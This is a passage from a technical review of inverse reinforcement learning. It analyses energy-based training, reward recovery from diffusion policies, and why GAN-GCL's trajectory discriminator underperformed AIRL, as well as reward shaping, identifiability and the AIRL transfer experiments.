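Without q(x), one cannot compute the importance weights exp(−E_θ(x))/q(x). Kim and Bengio trained an energy-based model anyway, by treating the generator's samples as if they came from the model. The gradient for the energy is then

E_p[∇E_θ(x)] − E_q[∇E_θ(x)]

Leaving out the generator's density means assuming that all the importance weights are equal, so the estimate of the partition function is correct only if the generator already samples from the model.

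The assumption causes a serious problem if the generator falls behind. If the energy can take any value at each x, a gradient step changes E_θ(x) in proportion to q(x) − p(x), regardless of the current energy. So if the generator keeps producing some kind of image too rarely, the energy of those images keeps falling without limit. With a structured discriminator, the correction stops when the model density reaches p(x), even if the generator never improves.

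The missing density also affects the generator's objective. Kim and Bengio wanted to minimise KL(q‖p_θ), which is the expected energy minus the entropy of q, plus a constant. The expected energy is easy to estimate from samples, but the entropy requires the density. They approximated the entropy using batch normalisation, which rescales each hidden unit's activations to a trainable mean and spread. They treated the activations as normally distributed and added up ½ log(2πeσ²) over all the units, where σ is a unit's trainable spread.

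This is a heuristic, because widely spread activations do not always produce varied images. For example, doubling every activation in one layer raises the estimated entropy, but the images stay the same if the next layer's normalisation undoes the doubling.

Kim and Bengio stress that a GAN discriminator may end up constant and lose much of what it learned, whereas their energy function stops changing without becoming flat, so one can still use it after training to compare any two inputs. The entropy term makes this possible. A generator that minimised expected energy alone could settle at the data distribution only if all the data had the same energy. With the exact entropy, the generator settles at q = p_θ, so when q also equals the data density p, the energy must be −log p plus a constant. With an approximate entropy, the energy settles wherever it balances the approximation, which may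 not be at −log p plus a constant.

Realistic samples do not show that the energy is correct. On two-dimensional data sets of 10,000 points, Kim and Bengio could compare plots of the learned energy with the data, and they matched well. For faces and bedrooms, they showed only generated images and assumed from these that the energy was well trained.

### Rewards from diffusion policies

A diffusion policy can avoid the density by using the gradient of its logarithm, the score ∇_a log π(a | s), which points in the direction where the log-density of an action rises fastest. The network learns the score by learning to remove noise added to expert actions. The method needs continuous actions but no normalising constant.

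Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, connect the score to the expert's values. For a soft-optimal expert with temperature α, log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α. V does not depend on the action, so differentiating removes it:

∇_a log π(a | s) = ∇_a Q(s, a)/α

The score is therefore proportional to the gradient of the soft Q-function. An ordinary diffusion network outputs a vector for each action, and these vectors need not be the gradient of any function. They could imply that action 1 is better than action 2, 2 better than 3, and 3 better than 1. EnergyFlow, Ji and colleagues' method, prevents this by having the network output a single energy E(s, a) and differentiating it to obtain the score.

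The learned energy equals −Q(s, a)/α plus an unknown offset for each state, so it can rank actions within a state but cannot compare actions in different states. Recovering log π would require each state's partition function, the integral of exp(−E(s, a)) over all actions. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an arbitrary offset may change the optimal policy when the energy serves as a reward over many steps. They also show that if the score is wrong by at most η, the energy difference between two actions is wrong by at most η times the distance between them. This bound assumes that the score is accurate at every action, including those the expert never took.

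To remove the offset, they subtract the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state. The resulting reward is

(Q(s, a) − average Q of random actions)/α

Unlike the centred reward, the soft advantage subtracts V(s), and a policy trained on it would reproduce the expert's policy. The centred reward adds a state-dependent bonus that is larger where random actions are much worse than good ones, so it can still change the optimal policy.

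In the main test of this reward, Ji and colleagues trained new agents for 200,000 steps on two simulated manipulation tasks, fitting a square nut onto a peg and passing a hammer between two robot arms. Agents trained on the raw energy stopped improving early. Those trained on the centred reward performed almost as well as those trained on a hand-designed dense reward, and adding a signal for task success worked best. Ji and colleagues say that centring bases the reward on state transitions, but their formula contains only the current state and action, so the reason for the improvement remains unclear.

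On the nut task, agents trained with the recovered reward succeeded 95.3% of the time, the same rate EnergyFlow reached by imitation alone. According to the paper's abstract, this reward outperforms those from adversarial IRL, but the reward test included no adversarial method. Other IRL methods appear only in the imitation tests. In those tests, EnergyFlow averaged 93.8% over five tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary diffusion policy and 69.8% for IQ-Learn, the best of the other IRL methods. On five Meta-World tasks, it averaged 92.5%, compared with 90.7% for the diffusion policy.

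The reward for a single step can be calculated from Q as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], which depends on the offsets between states. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) also starts from a diffusion policy's score, but recovers values and a reward in sequence. It trains each component once, using only recorded data, so it avoids the alternation between reward and policy that guided cost learning and GANs share.

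## Why does judging whole trajectories scale poorly?

GAN-GCL learned poorly when Fu and colleagues first tested it in 2017. They blamed this on judging whole trajectories, and their own method, AIRL, judges single steps instead.

### The first test of GAN-GCL

The test covered four simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings up a pole and balances it, and in Ant, Swimmer and Half-Cheetah, it moves a jointed body forwards. Each method received 50 demonstrations from an expert policy trained with TRPO on the true reward, and GAN-GCL used the same number of samples as AIRL and GAIL. The table gives average scores over five runs.

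| Task | Random policy | GAN-GCL | GAIL | AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −654.5 | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −179.6 |
| Ant | −108.1 | 460.6 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | −11.5 | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | −988.4 | −670.7 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 1,811.2 |

On Pendulum, GAN-GCL closed 83% of the gap between the random policy and the expert. It closed 35% of the gap on Ant, 11% on Half-Cheetah and less than 1% on Swimmer, while AIRL closed more than 80% on every task.

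Fu and colleagues also used the learned rewards to train new policies in altered environments. An ant with two disabled legs scored about −44 when trained on GAN-GCL's rewards, compared with 315.5 when trained on the true reward. The low score is weak evidence about whether such rewards transfer, because the method had already performed poorly on the original task.

Fu and colleagues give two explanations, and the final scores are compatible with either. When they introduce AIRL, they say that full trajectories can produce estimates with higher variance than single state-action pairs. When they discuss the scores, they say that a discriminator trained on trajectories "easily overfits and provides poor learning signal for the policy". High variance makes the updates noisy, and more samples from the policy would help. Overfitting means that the discriminator relies on accidental features of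 the demonstrations, and more policy samples might not help.

### How the gap grows with the length of an episode

The best discriminator's log-odds for a trajectory are log p(τ) − log q(τ). The first-state and transition probabilities cancel, which leaves a sum over steps:

log p(τ) − log q(τ) = Σ_t [log π_E(a_t | s_t) − log π(a_t | s_t)]

Here π_E is the expert's policy. The average of this sum over the expert's trajectories is KL(p‖q). Each step adds the KL divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the policy's, which is never negative, so the total cannot shrink as episodes get longer.

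Suppose every step offers two actions, and the expert picks the better one 90% of the time and an untrained policy 50% of the time. Each step then adds 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats to the KL divergence between the expert's trajectory distribution and the policy's.

| Steps | KL(p‖q) in nats | exp(KL) | Error rate of the best discriminator | Average weight in its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
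| 1 | 0.37 | 1.4 | 30% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 40 | 6% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 37 | 10^16 | 0.0001% | 0.0000016 |

The gap can grow much faster when actions are continuous, as they are in all four benchmark tasks. Two normal distributions with the same spread and means one standard deviation apart have a divergence of half a nat. If a policy's commands differ from the expert's by that much at each of six joints, the divergence is 3 nats per step, or 3,000 nats over 1,000 steps.

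The third column of the table shows roughly how many trajectories plain importance sampling would need. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. If the cost is already correct, the target is the expert's distribution. Estimating Z with samples from the untrained policy then takes about 40 trajectories for 10-step episodes and about 10^16 for 100-step episodes.

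The threshold is approximate. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the theorem with its two error bounds, which also depend on how widely the log-ratio varies around its average. For the 100-step example, the lower bound implies that even with 20 million trajectories, the estimate has at most a 15% chance of reaching half the true value of Z. Most estimates are far too low because the samples almost never include the kind of trajectory that contributes most to Z.

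An analysis based on variance gives an even larger number. In this example, the average squared weight is 1.64 to the power of the number of steps, or about 3 × 10^21 for 100 steps. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that rare, very large weights dominate averages of squared weights, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of the large ones. With either measure, the required sample grows exponentially with episode length.

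### Bounded weights and a discriminator that is too certain

GAN-GCL includes the demonstrations in its samples so, as shown earlier, no normalised weight can exceed 2 however long the episodes are. The exponential sample size required by plain importance sampling therefore does not by itself explain the benchmark results.

Long episodes also make demonstrations and policy trajectories too easy for the discriminator to tell apart. In the example, the log-odds over 10 steps average 3.7 for demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 2.1, and −5.1 for policy trajectories, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the two groups still overlap. Over 100 steps the averages are 37 and −51, but the standard deviations are only 7 and 11, because they grow with the square root of the length. The best discriminator then misclassifies about one trajectory in a million.

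As derived earlier, the discriminator's gradient weights each demonstration by 1 − D and each policy trajectory by D. The last column of the table shows the average weight under the best discriminator, and this average is the same for both groups. At the optimum, the two groups' contributions cancel, so the gradient is zero regardless of how large the weights are. Small weights do harm if they appear before the learned cost is right.

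Near-zero weights can appear very early in training. Suppose the model has learned only that the expert picks the better action 80% of the time, when the true rate is 90%. Over 100 steps, this crude model already separates the demonstrations from the untrained policy's trajectories almost perfectly. The average weight is less than one in a billion for a demonstration and about 0.0009 for a policy trajectory. Most of that 0.0009 comes from the roughly one policy trajectory in 570 that has the better action in at least 65 steps. A batch of 100 trajectories usually contains none of these, so most updates change almost nothing, and an occasional update depends on a single unusual trajectory. The estimates therefore have high variance in this sense, even though no weight exceeds 2. If the discriminator judged single steps with the same crude model, the average weights would be 0.42 for demonstrations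 and 0.45 for the policy.

This stall need not be permanent. The policy trains on the log-odds, which do not flatten out when D approaches 0 or 1, and the crude model already favours the better action. Training would therefore raise the policy's rate of better actions from 50% towards 80%. At 80%, the policy is 3.7 nats from the expert over 100 steps, as close as the untrained policy was over 10 steps. It also matches the current model, so the discriminator's gradient is again half the likelihood gradient. GAN-GCL can thus progress in stages if the learned cost favours better actions and the policy step succeeds.

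Judging long trajectories has an advantage when the policy is close to the expert. A policy that picks the better action 87% of the time is hard to distinguish from the expert from a single action, but over 1,000 steps the divergence adds up to 4.3 nats, enough for a good classifier to tell most trajectories apart.

The structured form also gives the discriminator a large initial offset in its log-odds. In the 100-step example, every trajectory has log q(τ) = −69, so an untrained network with an output and bias of zero would start with log-odds of 69 and classify every trajectory as real with near certainty. The bias has to correct this offset before the discriminator can learn anything else. For a single step, the offset is only 0.69.

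### Fifty demonstrations are fifty examples

If each of 50 demonstrations has 1,000 steps, a discriminator that judges whole trajectories has only 50 positive examples, while one that judges single steps has 50,000, although neighbouring steps are strongly correlated. Each trajectory is also a much larger input than a single step. With 20 numbers per step, a trajectory contains 20,000 numbers, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can separate a few hundred examples under almost any labelling. The discriminator may therefore rely on an accidental feature unrelated to the task, such as the position of one leg at step 317.

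Finn and colleagues define a trajectory's cost as the sum of the costs of its steps, so the discriminator has to apply the same function at every step and cannot single out step 317. But a flexible neural network can still assign low cost to the particular states in the recordings. Unlike the crude model in the previous example, such a cost provides no useful guidance for the policy, so training the policy may not restore the overlap.

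A discriminator can reach high accuracy on the training data either by overfitting or by learning real differences between the two groups that justify its certainty. Testing it on held-out demonstrations could show which had happened, because an overfitted discriminator would misclassify many of them. Fu and colleagues report no such test.

The policy may also receive a noisier signal. A single discriminator score for the whole trajectory doesn't identify which actions raised or lowered it. In the 100-step example, choosing the better action at one particular step raises the log-odds by 2.2, while the other 99 choices add noise with a standard deviation of 11. The effect of that one choice reaches two standard errors after about 400 trajectories, compared with 36 for a 10-step episode. The number of trajectories needed grows linearly with episode length, not exponentially. A cost function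 that sums over steps avoids much of the problem because it scores each action separately.

### Guided cost learning on a real robot

Guided cost learning also compares whole trajectories, and it worked on a real robot. Finn and colleagues tested it by having a PR2, a two-armed research robot, place a dish in a rack and pour almonds from one cup into another, with 20 to 30 human demonstrations per task. Each episode lasted five seconds, or 100 steps. They compared the method with relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that also estimates Z from sampled trajectories but does not adapt its sampler.

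| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained with the cost | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Guided cost learning needed only 90 sampled trajectories to learn the dish task, and 75 and 130 for two positions of the target cup. Both methods used whole trajectories and a neural-network cost, so whole trajectories alone do not make learning impossible at this length. Only the method whose sampler moved towards low-cost behaviour succeeded, which also supports the account of the growing gap.

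The last column shows that the cost was less reliable than the policy. On the pouring task, a new policy trained for a different cup position using the finished cost succeeded much less often than one trained alongside the cost. Finn and colleagues say that for complex robotic skills, the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, but that one can still keep the policy and discard the cost.

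Several measures kept the problem manageable. The initial controller roughly tracked the average demonstration, so the sampler started near the expert instead of at random. A bound on KL divergence limited how much each policy update could change the trajectory distribution. The controllers were linear with Gaussian noise, and the algorithm fitted a local linear model of the dynamics at each time step, which made policy optimisation efficient. Gleave and Toyer describe the paper's tricks, including the mixture with demonstrations and the design of the cost, as necessary for the method to work in practice.

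Two of these measures addressed overfitting. One penalised abrupt changes in the slope of the cost over time. Without it, the learned behaviour failed to insert a peg into a hole in simulation. The other encouraged the cost to fall steadily during each demonstration, which suits tasks with a clear end state. The printed formula, however, penalises only rises of more than 1 per step. This second penalty helped in three of the four settings where Finn and colleagues tested it. Neither penalty would be an obvious choice for a task such as running, which has no end state.

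A small simulation in the same paper suggests that good behaviour does not require an accurate estimate of Z. With 40 demonstrations from known distributions, guided cost learning produced trajectories whose mean and variance were close to the true values. Yet the KL divergence from the true distribution, summed over 100 steps, was 231 nats. If this figure approximates the divergence between whole trajectories, plain importance sampling from the learned policy would need about 10^100 samples to estimate Z accurately for the true cost.

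### Comparing trajectories, windows and single steps

Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, compared different lengths more directly. Their method, ASAF, replaces the Boltzmann model in the structured discriminator with a second policy π̃:

D(τ) = Π_t π̃(a_t | s_t) / (Π_t π̃(a_t | s_t) + Π_t π(a_t | s_t))

A policy's action probabilities sum to one, so there is no Z to estimate. After training the discriminator for a while, the algorithm copies π̃ into the generator and collects new trajectories. It therefore needs no reinforcement learning, which rules out an unsuccessful policy step, one possible cause of GAN-GCL's failure.

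Copying the policy also prevents the discriminator from being too certain at the start of each round, because π̃ and π are then identical and D is ½ for every trajectory, whatever its length. Goodfellow's result on self-contrastive estimation implies that the first gradient step is half the likelihood gradient, which for a policy is the behavioural cloning gradient. Later steps in the round differ from this gradient as the two policies separate.

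With 10 demonstrations, ASAF quickly reached the expert's performance on six simple control tasks, whether it was applied to whole trajectories, windows of a fixed number of steps or single steps. The episodes were not very short. In CartPole and MountainCar, the score counts steps, and the expert's scores correspond to about 200 and 108 steps.

On the larger locomotion tasks, where Barde and colleagues used 25 demonstrations, the versions that judged windows or single steps performed well, but the version that judged whole trajectories learned more slowly. Half-Cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, while Hopper, Walker2d and Ant episodes end early if the body falls.

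Barde and colleagues attribute this to how often each version could update. The whole-trajectory version collected 25 episodes before each update, which is 25,000 steps on Half-Cheetah. The other two updated every 2,000 steps, so they could update more than twelve times as often for the same amount of simulation. This explanation does not depend on high-variance estimates or overfitting.

The researchers tried window lengths of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 steps, and chose 100 for Walker2d and 200 for the other three tasks. Comparing only 100 or 200 steps at a time can therefore work well even on the kind of task where GAN-GCL failed. Using windows also provides more examples. A 1,000-step demonstration contains 801 overlapping windows of 200 steps, so 25 demonstrations yield about 20,000 windows, though neighbouring ones are nearly identical. However, this approach requires assuming that the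 expert and the policy are equally likely to reach the first state of each window, which is generally false until the policy imitates the expert.

On a version of the video game Pommerman in which the agent had to eliminate a randomly moving opponent, all three versions of ASAF did better than GAIL and AIRL, so judging whole trajectories was no obstacle there. But behavioural cloning also beat GAIL and AIRL, so the task may have suited methods that learn the policy directly.

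These experiments tested imitation, not reward learning. ASAF learns action probabilities, whose logarithms are soft advantages if the expert is soft-optimal. Barde and colleagues leave the recovery of robust rewards to future work. Roy's 2024 thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reprints their article as a chapter, so it does not provide a second test.

### How much rests on one comparison

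Later accounts often repeat the variance explanation without retesting it. *f-IRL* (2020) states, citing Fu and colleagues, that GAN-GCL performs poorly because density ratios over trajectories have high variance. Gleave and Toyer cite the same table of scores but say only that judging entire trajectories can complicate training. Yu and colleagues also give high variance as the reason for moving to single steps.

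Papers disagree about what the original test compared. *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data* (2023) states that Fu and colleagues ran GAN-GCL on state-action pairs and that nobody had tested it on trajectories, but Fu and colleagues describe their GAN-GCL discriminator as trained over trajectories. The 2023 paper's method judges aggregated data from whole trajectories, and in an ablation it performed better than GAN-GCL's architecture applied to the same kind of data. This suggests that the architecture matters as well as the length of the input.

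The original comparison covers four tasks with five runs each, and its table of scores doesn't report the spread between runs. The implementation may also have put GAN-GCL at a disadvantage. For the three locomotion tasks, each policy update used 10,000 steps, which is only ten trajectories if an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminators of both AIRL and GAN-GCL on policy samples from the previous 20 iterations. The discriminator should then use the density of the mixture of those policies, but their appendix doesn't mention this correction. Without it, the error would be far larger for trajectories than for steps. If an older policy picked the better action 50% of the time and the current one picks it 80% of the time, the current policy's log density for an old trajectory is too low by 22 nats on average over 100 steps, but by only 0.22 nats for one step.

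Overfitting is a plausible explanation because even discriminators that judge single steps overfit. Barde and colleagues found that GAIL learned much more efficiently with a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing sharply between similar inputs, and they attribute the improvement to reduced overfitting. A trajectory discriminator has far fewer examples to learn from, so it should need such regularisation even more. Fu and colleagues do not mention using a gradient penalty for GAN-GCL.

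The evidence thus fits a shortage of independent examples and infrequent updates better than it fits exploding importance weights, which GAN-GCL does not have. But the evidence does not show how much each factor contributed. An experiment to measure this would need to vary the length of the trajectory segments the discriminator judges, keep the demonstrations, number of updates and policy optimiser the same, and measure the discriminator's loss on held-out trajectories.

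## What changes when the discriminator judges single steps?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues tested against GAN-GCL, keeps the structured discriminator but applies it to one state and action at a time. This works much better on long tasks, but it changes what the discriminator learns. During training, the learned function depends on the current policy as well as the expert. At the end of training, it equals the expert's soft advantage, and turning that into a reward requires further assumptions.

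### From trajectories to steps

If the learned function in GAN-GCL is a sum over steps, so are the discriminator's log-odds, and each step contributes f(s, a) − log π(a | s). AIRL uses this one term as the log-odds for a single step, which gives

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Kang points out that AIRL's formula does not follow from the trajectory version. An exact single-step classifier would have to account for all the ways the expert and the policy can reach state s, but AIRL's formula contains only the probability of the action. The formula is justified by its effect on training, which is close to that of GAN-GCL.

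The effect on the policy is the same as when the discriminator judges whole trajectories. The policy maximises the expected sum of the log-odds, f(s, a) − log π(a | s), over a trajectory, which equals expected total f plus causal entropy. This holds for any f and any current policy.

### Where the proof needs an optimal policy

The discriminator's side of the argument is weaker. Maximum likelihood would change f in the direction

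E_E[∇f] − E_f[∇f]

where E_E averages over the expert's steps and E_f over the steps of the policy that is soft-optimal for the reward f. A gradient step on AIRL's discriminator changes f in the direction

E_E[(1 − D)∇f] − E_π[D∇f]

To connect the two, Fu and colleagues multiply the numerator and denominator of D by d_π(s), the frequency with which the current policy visits s. The numerator becomes exp f(s, a) · d_π(s), which they use in place of the soft-optimal policy's frequency of s and a. They say these quantities match when the current policy already maximises its objective. GAN-GCL's gradient equals that of guided cost learning for any policy, but AIRL's proof works only if the policy is already optimal.

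Even an optimal policy does not guarantee the equivalence. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and f is 1 for one action and 0 for the other. The soft-optimal policy picks them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, but exp f is 2.72 and 1, which add up to 3.72 instead of one. The discriminator then outputs 0.79 for both actions, so training lowers f until exp f adds up to one. GAN-GCL normalises the whole model with a single number, Z, but in AIRL exp f must sum to one separately in every state, so f must already be a soft advantage. Zhan and colleagues assume this in their proof, but nothing guarantees it during training.

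### Dependence on state visits

We can work out what the discriminator learns against a policy that does not yet match the expert. The expert produces the pair (s, a) with frequency d_E(s) π_E(a | s), and the policy produces it with frequency d_π(s) π(a | s). The log-odds of the best discriminator are the logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies. Setting them equal to f(s, a) − log π(a | s) gives

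f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s))

The policy's action probabilities cancel out of the best f, as they did in GAN-GCL, but the frequencies with which it visits states do not. In the trajectory version, the probability of reaching a state depends on the earlier actions in the trajectory, and the discriminator subtracts the policy's contribution to that probability. AIRL's discriminator subtracts only the log-probability of the current action, so the best f changes whenever the policy starts to visit different states. AIRL therefore loses the independence from the generator that Finn and colleagues hoped would stabilise training.

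Suppose an agent turns left or right, then makes one more choice in the room it reaches. The expert turns left 90% of the time. The table shows the state-visit term in each room and what the policy would do if we held the resulting f fixed and trained the policy to its optimum.

| Current policy turns left | Term in left room | Term in right room | Retrained policy turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.59 | −1.61 | 98.8% |
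| 98.8% | −0.09 | +2.10 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 90% |

In the first row, the expert's preference for turning left contributes log 9 ≈ 2.20 to the policy's log-odds. The difference between the rooms adds another 2.20, so the method counts the preference twice and the policy overshoots. In the next round the policy returns to 50%, and it would alternate between these two values forever. If the agent made ten choices in the room instead of one, the rooms would differ by 22 and the overshoot would be much larger. With GAN-GCL's best discriminator, the policy would reach 90% in the first round.

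Small policy steps prevent the oscillation. In this example, a policy that moves halfway to its new optimum in log-odds reaches 90% immediately. TRPO, the policy optimiser Fu and colleagues use, also limits the size of its steps.

The state-visit term also helps training by rewarding the policy for visiting the states the expert visits, but it disappears as the policy improves. Fu and colleagues observe that rewards from IRL methods often explain behaviour only near the current policy, because the reward can lose the signal it gave to an earlier one. A new policy trained from scratch may then learn little from the finished reward. They therefore also train the discriminator on samples from older policies, which keeps some of the state-visit term in f but moves f slightly away from the soft advantage.

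When the policy matches the expert, the two visit each state equally often and f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s), the soft advantage. Kang notes that this is the log of the expert's choice probabilities, which economists estimate directly from how often people choose each option.

### Why an advantage is not yet a reward

GAN-GCL's optimal function was the sum of log π_E over a trajectory. AIRL gives a value for each step, but these values combine the immediate reward with the value of what follows. In a deterministic environment,

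log π_E(a | s) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The last two terms are an example of potential shaping. For any function Φ of the state, called a potential, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only a term for the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, and also proved that no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy if the dynamics are unknown. The soft advantage is the true reward shaped with Φ = V.

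Cao and colleagues describe every reward that fits a given soft-optimal policy. Choose any function v of the state. There is exactly one reward for which the policy is soft-optimal and v is the soft value function:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

With v = 0 this is log π itself, and with v = V it is the true reward. With 16 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 64 numbers, but the policy supplies only 48 independent ones because the action probabilities in each state add up to one. The remaining 16 are the values of v, one for each state, and behaviour does not determine any of them.

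The ambiguity does little harm if the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that log π then gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. Shaping changes the value of a starting state by the same amount under both policies.

Shaping can make an agent act badly when the dynamics change. In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent in state S can go to A, where it earns 1, or to B, where it loses 1, and then returns to S. Shaping can move these rewards one step earlier, so that the agent earns 1 for choosing action a in S and loses 1 for choosing b. In the original environment, an agent trained on either reward goes to A. If the actions are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent trained on the original reward switches to b, but one trained on the shaped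 reward keeps choosing a and loses 1 under the original reward on every visit to B.

### Separating the reward from the value

Fu and colleagues try to separate the two parts by giving f a special form:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g and h are both learned functions, with g meant to be the reward and h meant to absorb the shaping. Because g depends only on the state, it cannot represent a bonus for copying the expert's action.

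*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines a reward as disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics under consideration. It proves that when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned state-only reward that explains the behaviour is disentangled for all dynamics, provided the environment's states are sufficiently connected. It also has a theorem that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. This theorem also requires the true reward to be state-only, because a true reward that depends on actions would itself be disentangled.

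For AIRL itself, they prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals V plus a constant. The proof is short. At the optimum, f equals the soft advantage, so for every possible transition

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Let Δ = h − V be the error in h. Rearranging gives

γΔ(s′) = r(s) − g(s) + Δ(s)

The right-hand side does not depend on the action, so if two actions in the same state lead to different next states, Δ must be equal in both next states. We call two such next states linked. If a chain of links connects every pair of states, Δ is a constant c everywhere, and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

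Kang restates the result with all its conditions. The true reward and g must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, the links must connect all the states, and training must reach the exact optimum. Kang shows that the result can fail if any of these conditions is missing.

If g may depend on the action, it can offset any choice of h and still fit perfectly, so the full ambiguity returns. If the true reward depends on actions, for example because movement costs energy, a state-only g usually cannot fit. Cao and colleagues show how to detect this from behaviour. In the problem with 16 states and 4 actions, 48 differences in log-probability would all have to follow from 16 values, so most policies fit no state-only reward. Restricting g to states can also hurt imitation. On Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward, less than half its score without the restriction,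 though the drop was small on the other three benchmark tasks.

**Connected states.** Suppose an agent alternates at every step between one of several homes and one of several offices. The homes are linked to each other and so are the offices, but no home is linked to an office. Adding c to the reward at every home and subtracting c/γ at every office never affects a decision, because the agent alternates between the two whatever it chooses. We therefore could not tell from its behaviour whether it enjoys being at home or at work.

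**The exact optimum.** If the discriminator is optimal but the policy does not yet match the expert, f contains the state-visit term. This term depends only on the state, so g can absorb it. If the other conditions hold, the same proof gives

g(s) = r(s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)) + constant

The recovered reward is thus too high in states that the expert visits more often than the policy does. With the policy that turns left half the time, the left room's reward relative to the right room's would be 2.20 too high.

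### Random dynamics

When transitions are random, f depends on which next state occurs, but the expert's log-probability for the action does not. In the earlier gamble with payoffs of +2 and −2 and a 75% chance of winning, f must therefore be the same whether the agent wins or loses. This means h, and then g, must be equal in the two outcome states. The fit is perfect when g is 1 higher for both outcomes than for playing safe. AIRL thus assigns the gamble's average payoff to both winning and losing, which is the single-step form of the luck problem described earlier.

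Zhan and colleagues replace h(s′) with its expected value, which they compute from a learned model of the transitions:

f(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

This function can equal the soft advantage exactly. The method also uses the transition model to generate additional training data, and its loss in performance has a proven bound that shrinks to zero with the model's error. In experiments, it did better than existing methods on locomotion tasks with random dynamics and about as well on deterministic ones.

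Kang explains that this repair solves only half the problem. In the gamble, the expected value determines the average of the two payoffs but not each payoff, so +2 and −2 fit no better than +1 and +1. Zhan and colleagues also let the reward depend on the action, which brings back the shaping ambiguity even in deterministic environments.

The fair gamble is also a counterexample to Fu and colleagues' theorem about state-only rewards, which they state without requiring deterministic dynamics. If the agent returns to the start after each outcome and can also wait there, all states are linked, and a reward of zero everywhere explains its behaviour as well as the true payoffs do. Both rewards are state-only, but they lead to different policies once the odds change. The proof relies on the assumption that if all actions have the same expected potential, all the next states have the same potential.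 This is true for deterministic transitions but can fail for random ones.

Cao and colleagues criticise the theorem for not stating precisely what role the actions play, and they give the exact condition. A state-only reward that fits the behaviour is unique up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value does not depend on the action. The fair gamble violates this condition, because a function equal to 1 after a win, −1 after a loss and 0 elsewhere has an expected next value of zero for every action. When transitions are deterministic, or when each state has as many independent actions as possible next states, the condition requires only that all states are linked.

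### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues tested whether AIRL's rewards still work when the environment changes. In each experiment, they learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a new policy in another.

The simplest test used randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The agent received a reward of 1 for any action in one state and 0 in all others. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on the recovered reward under new transition probabilities was optimal. When g also depended on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and the policy trained on that was only slightly better than random.

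Fu and colleagues drew the transition matrices at random, so the transitions were probably stochastic, in which case their theorem for AIRL does not apply. But the condition from Cao and colleagues very likely holds. Comparing the 4 actions in each of the 16 states gives 48 equations for 16 unknown values, and a system like this drawn at random almost never has a solution other than one in which all 16 values are equal.

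In the second test, a point moved through a small maze to a goal. The only way around a wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. The state-action versions had learned to reward the old path, which was now blocked.

The third test used the simulated four-legged ant. The researchers learned a reward for running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of the ant's front legs so that it needed a new gait. The average scores over five runs were 130.3 for state-only AIRL, −43.4 for GAN-GCL with a state-only reward, −44.8 for GAN-GCL with a state-action reward, and −58.8 for the policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant. Training on the true reward gave 315.5. The original ant had run sideways, but the disabled ant trained with AIRL's reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs.

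These results support the theory because the state-only reward transferred and the state-action reward did not. The comparison with GAN-GCL is less informative, both because GAN-GCL performed poorly on the healthy ant and because the reward functions differed in form. AIRL's g was linear in the state, with a neural network only for h, whereas GAN-GCL used a neural network for its whole discriminator. A linear function is less able to fit accidental features of the demonstrations, and it suits a task that mainly rewards forward speed if the state includes speed.

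The more recent *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* compares learned and true rewards on the same states and actions in six simulated maze and manipulation tasks. AIRL's rewards had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true ones, which is moderate agreement. Because the comparison doesn't change the dynamics, it doesn't test whether the rewards would transfer.

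### Recovering the reward without a game

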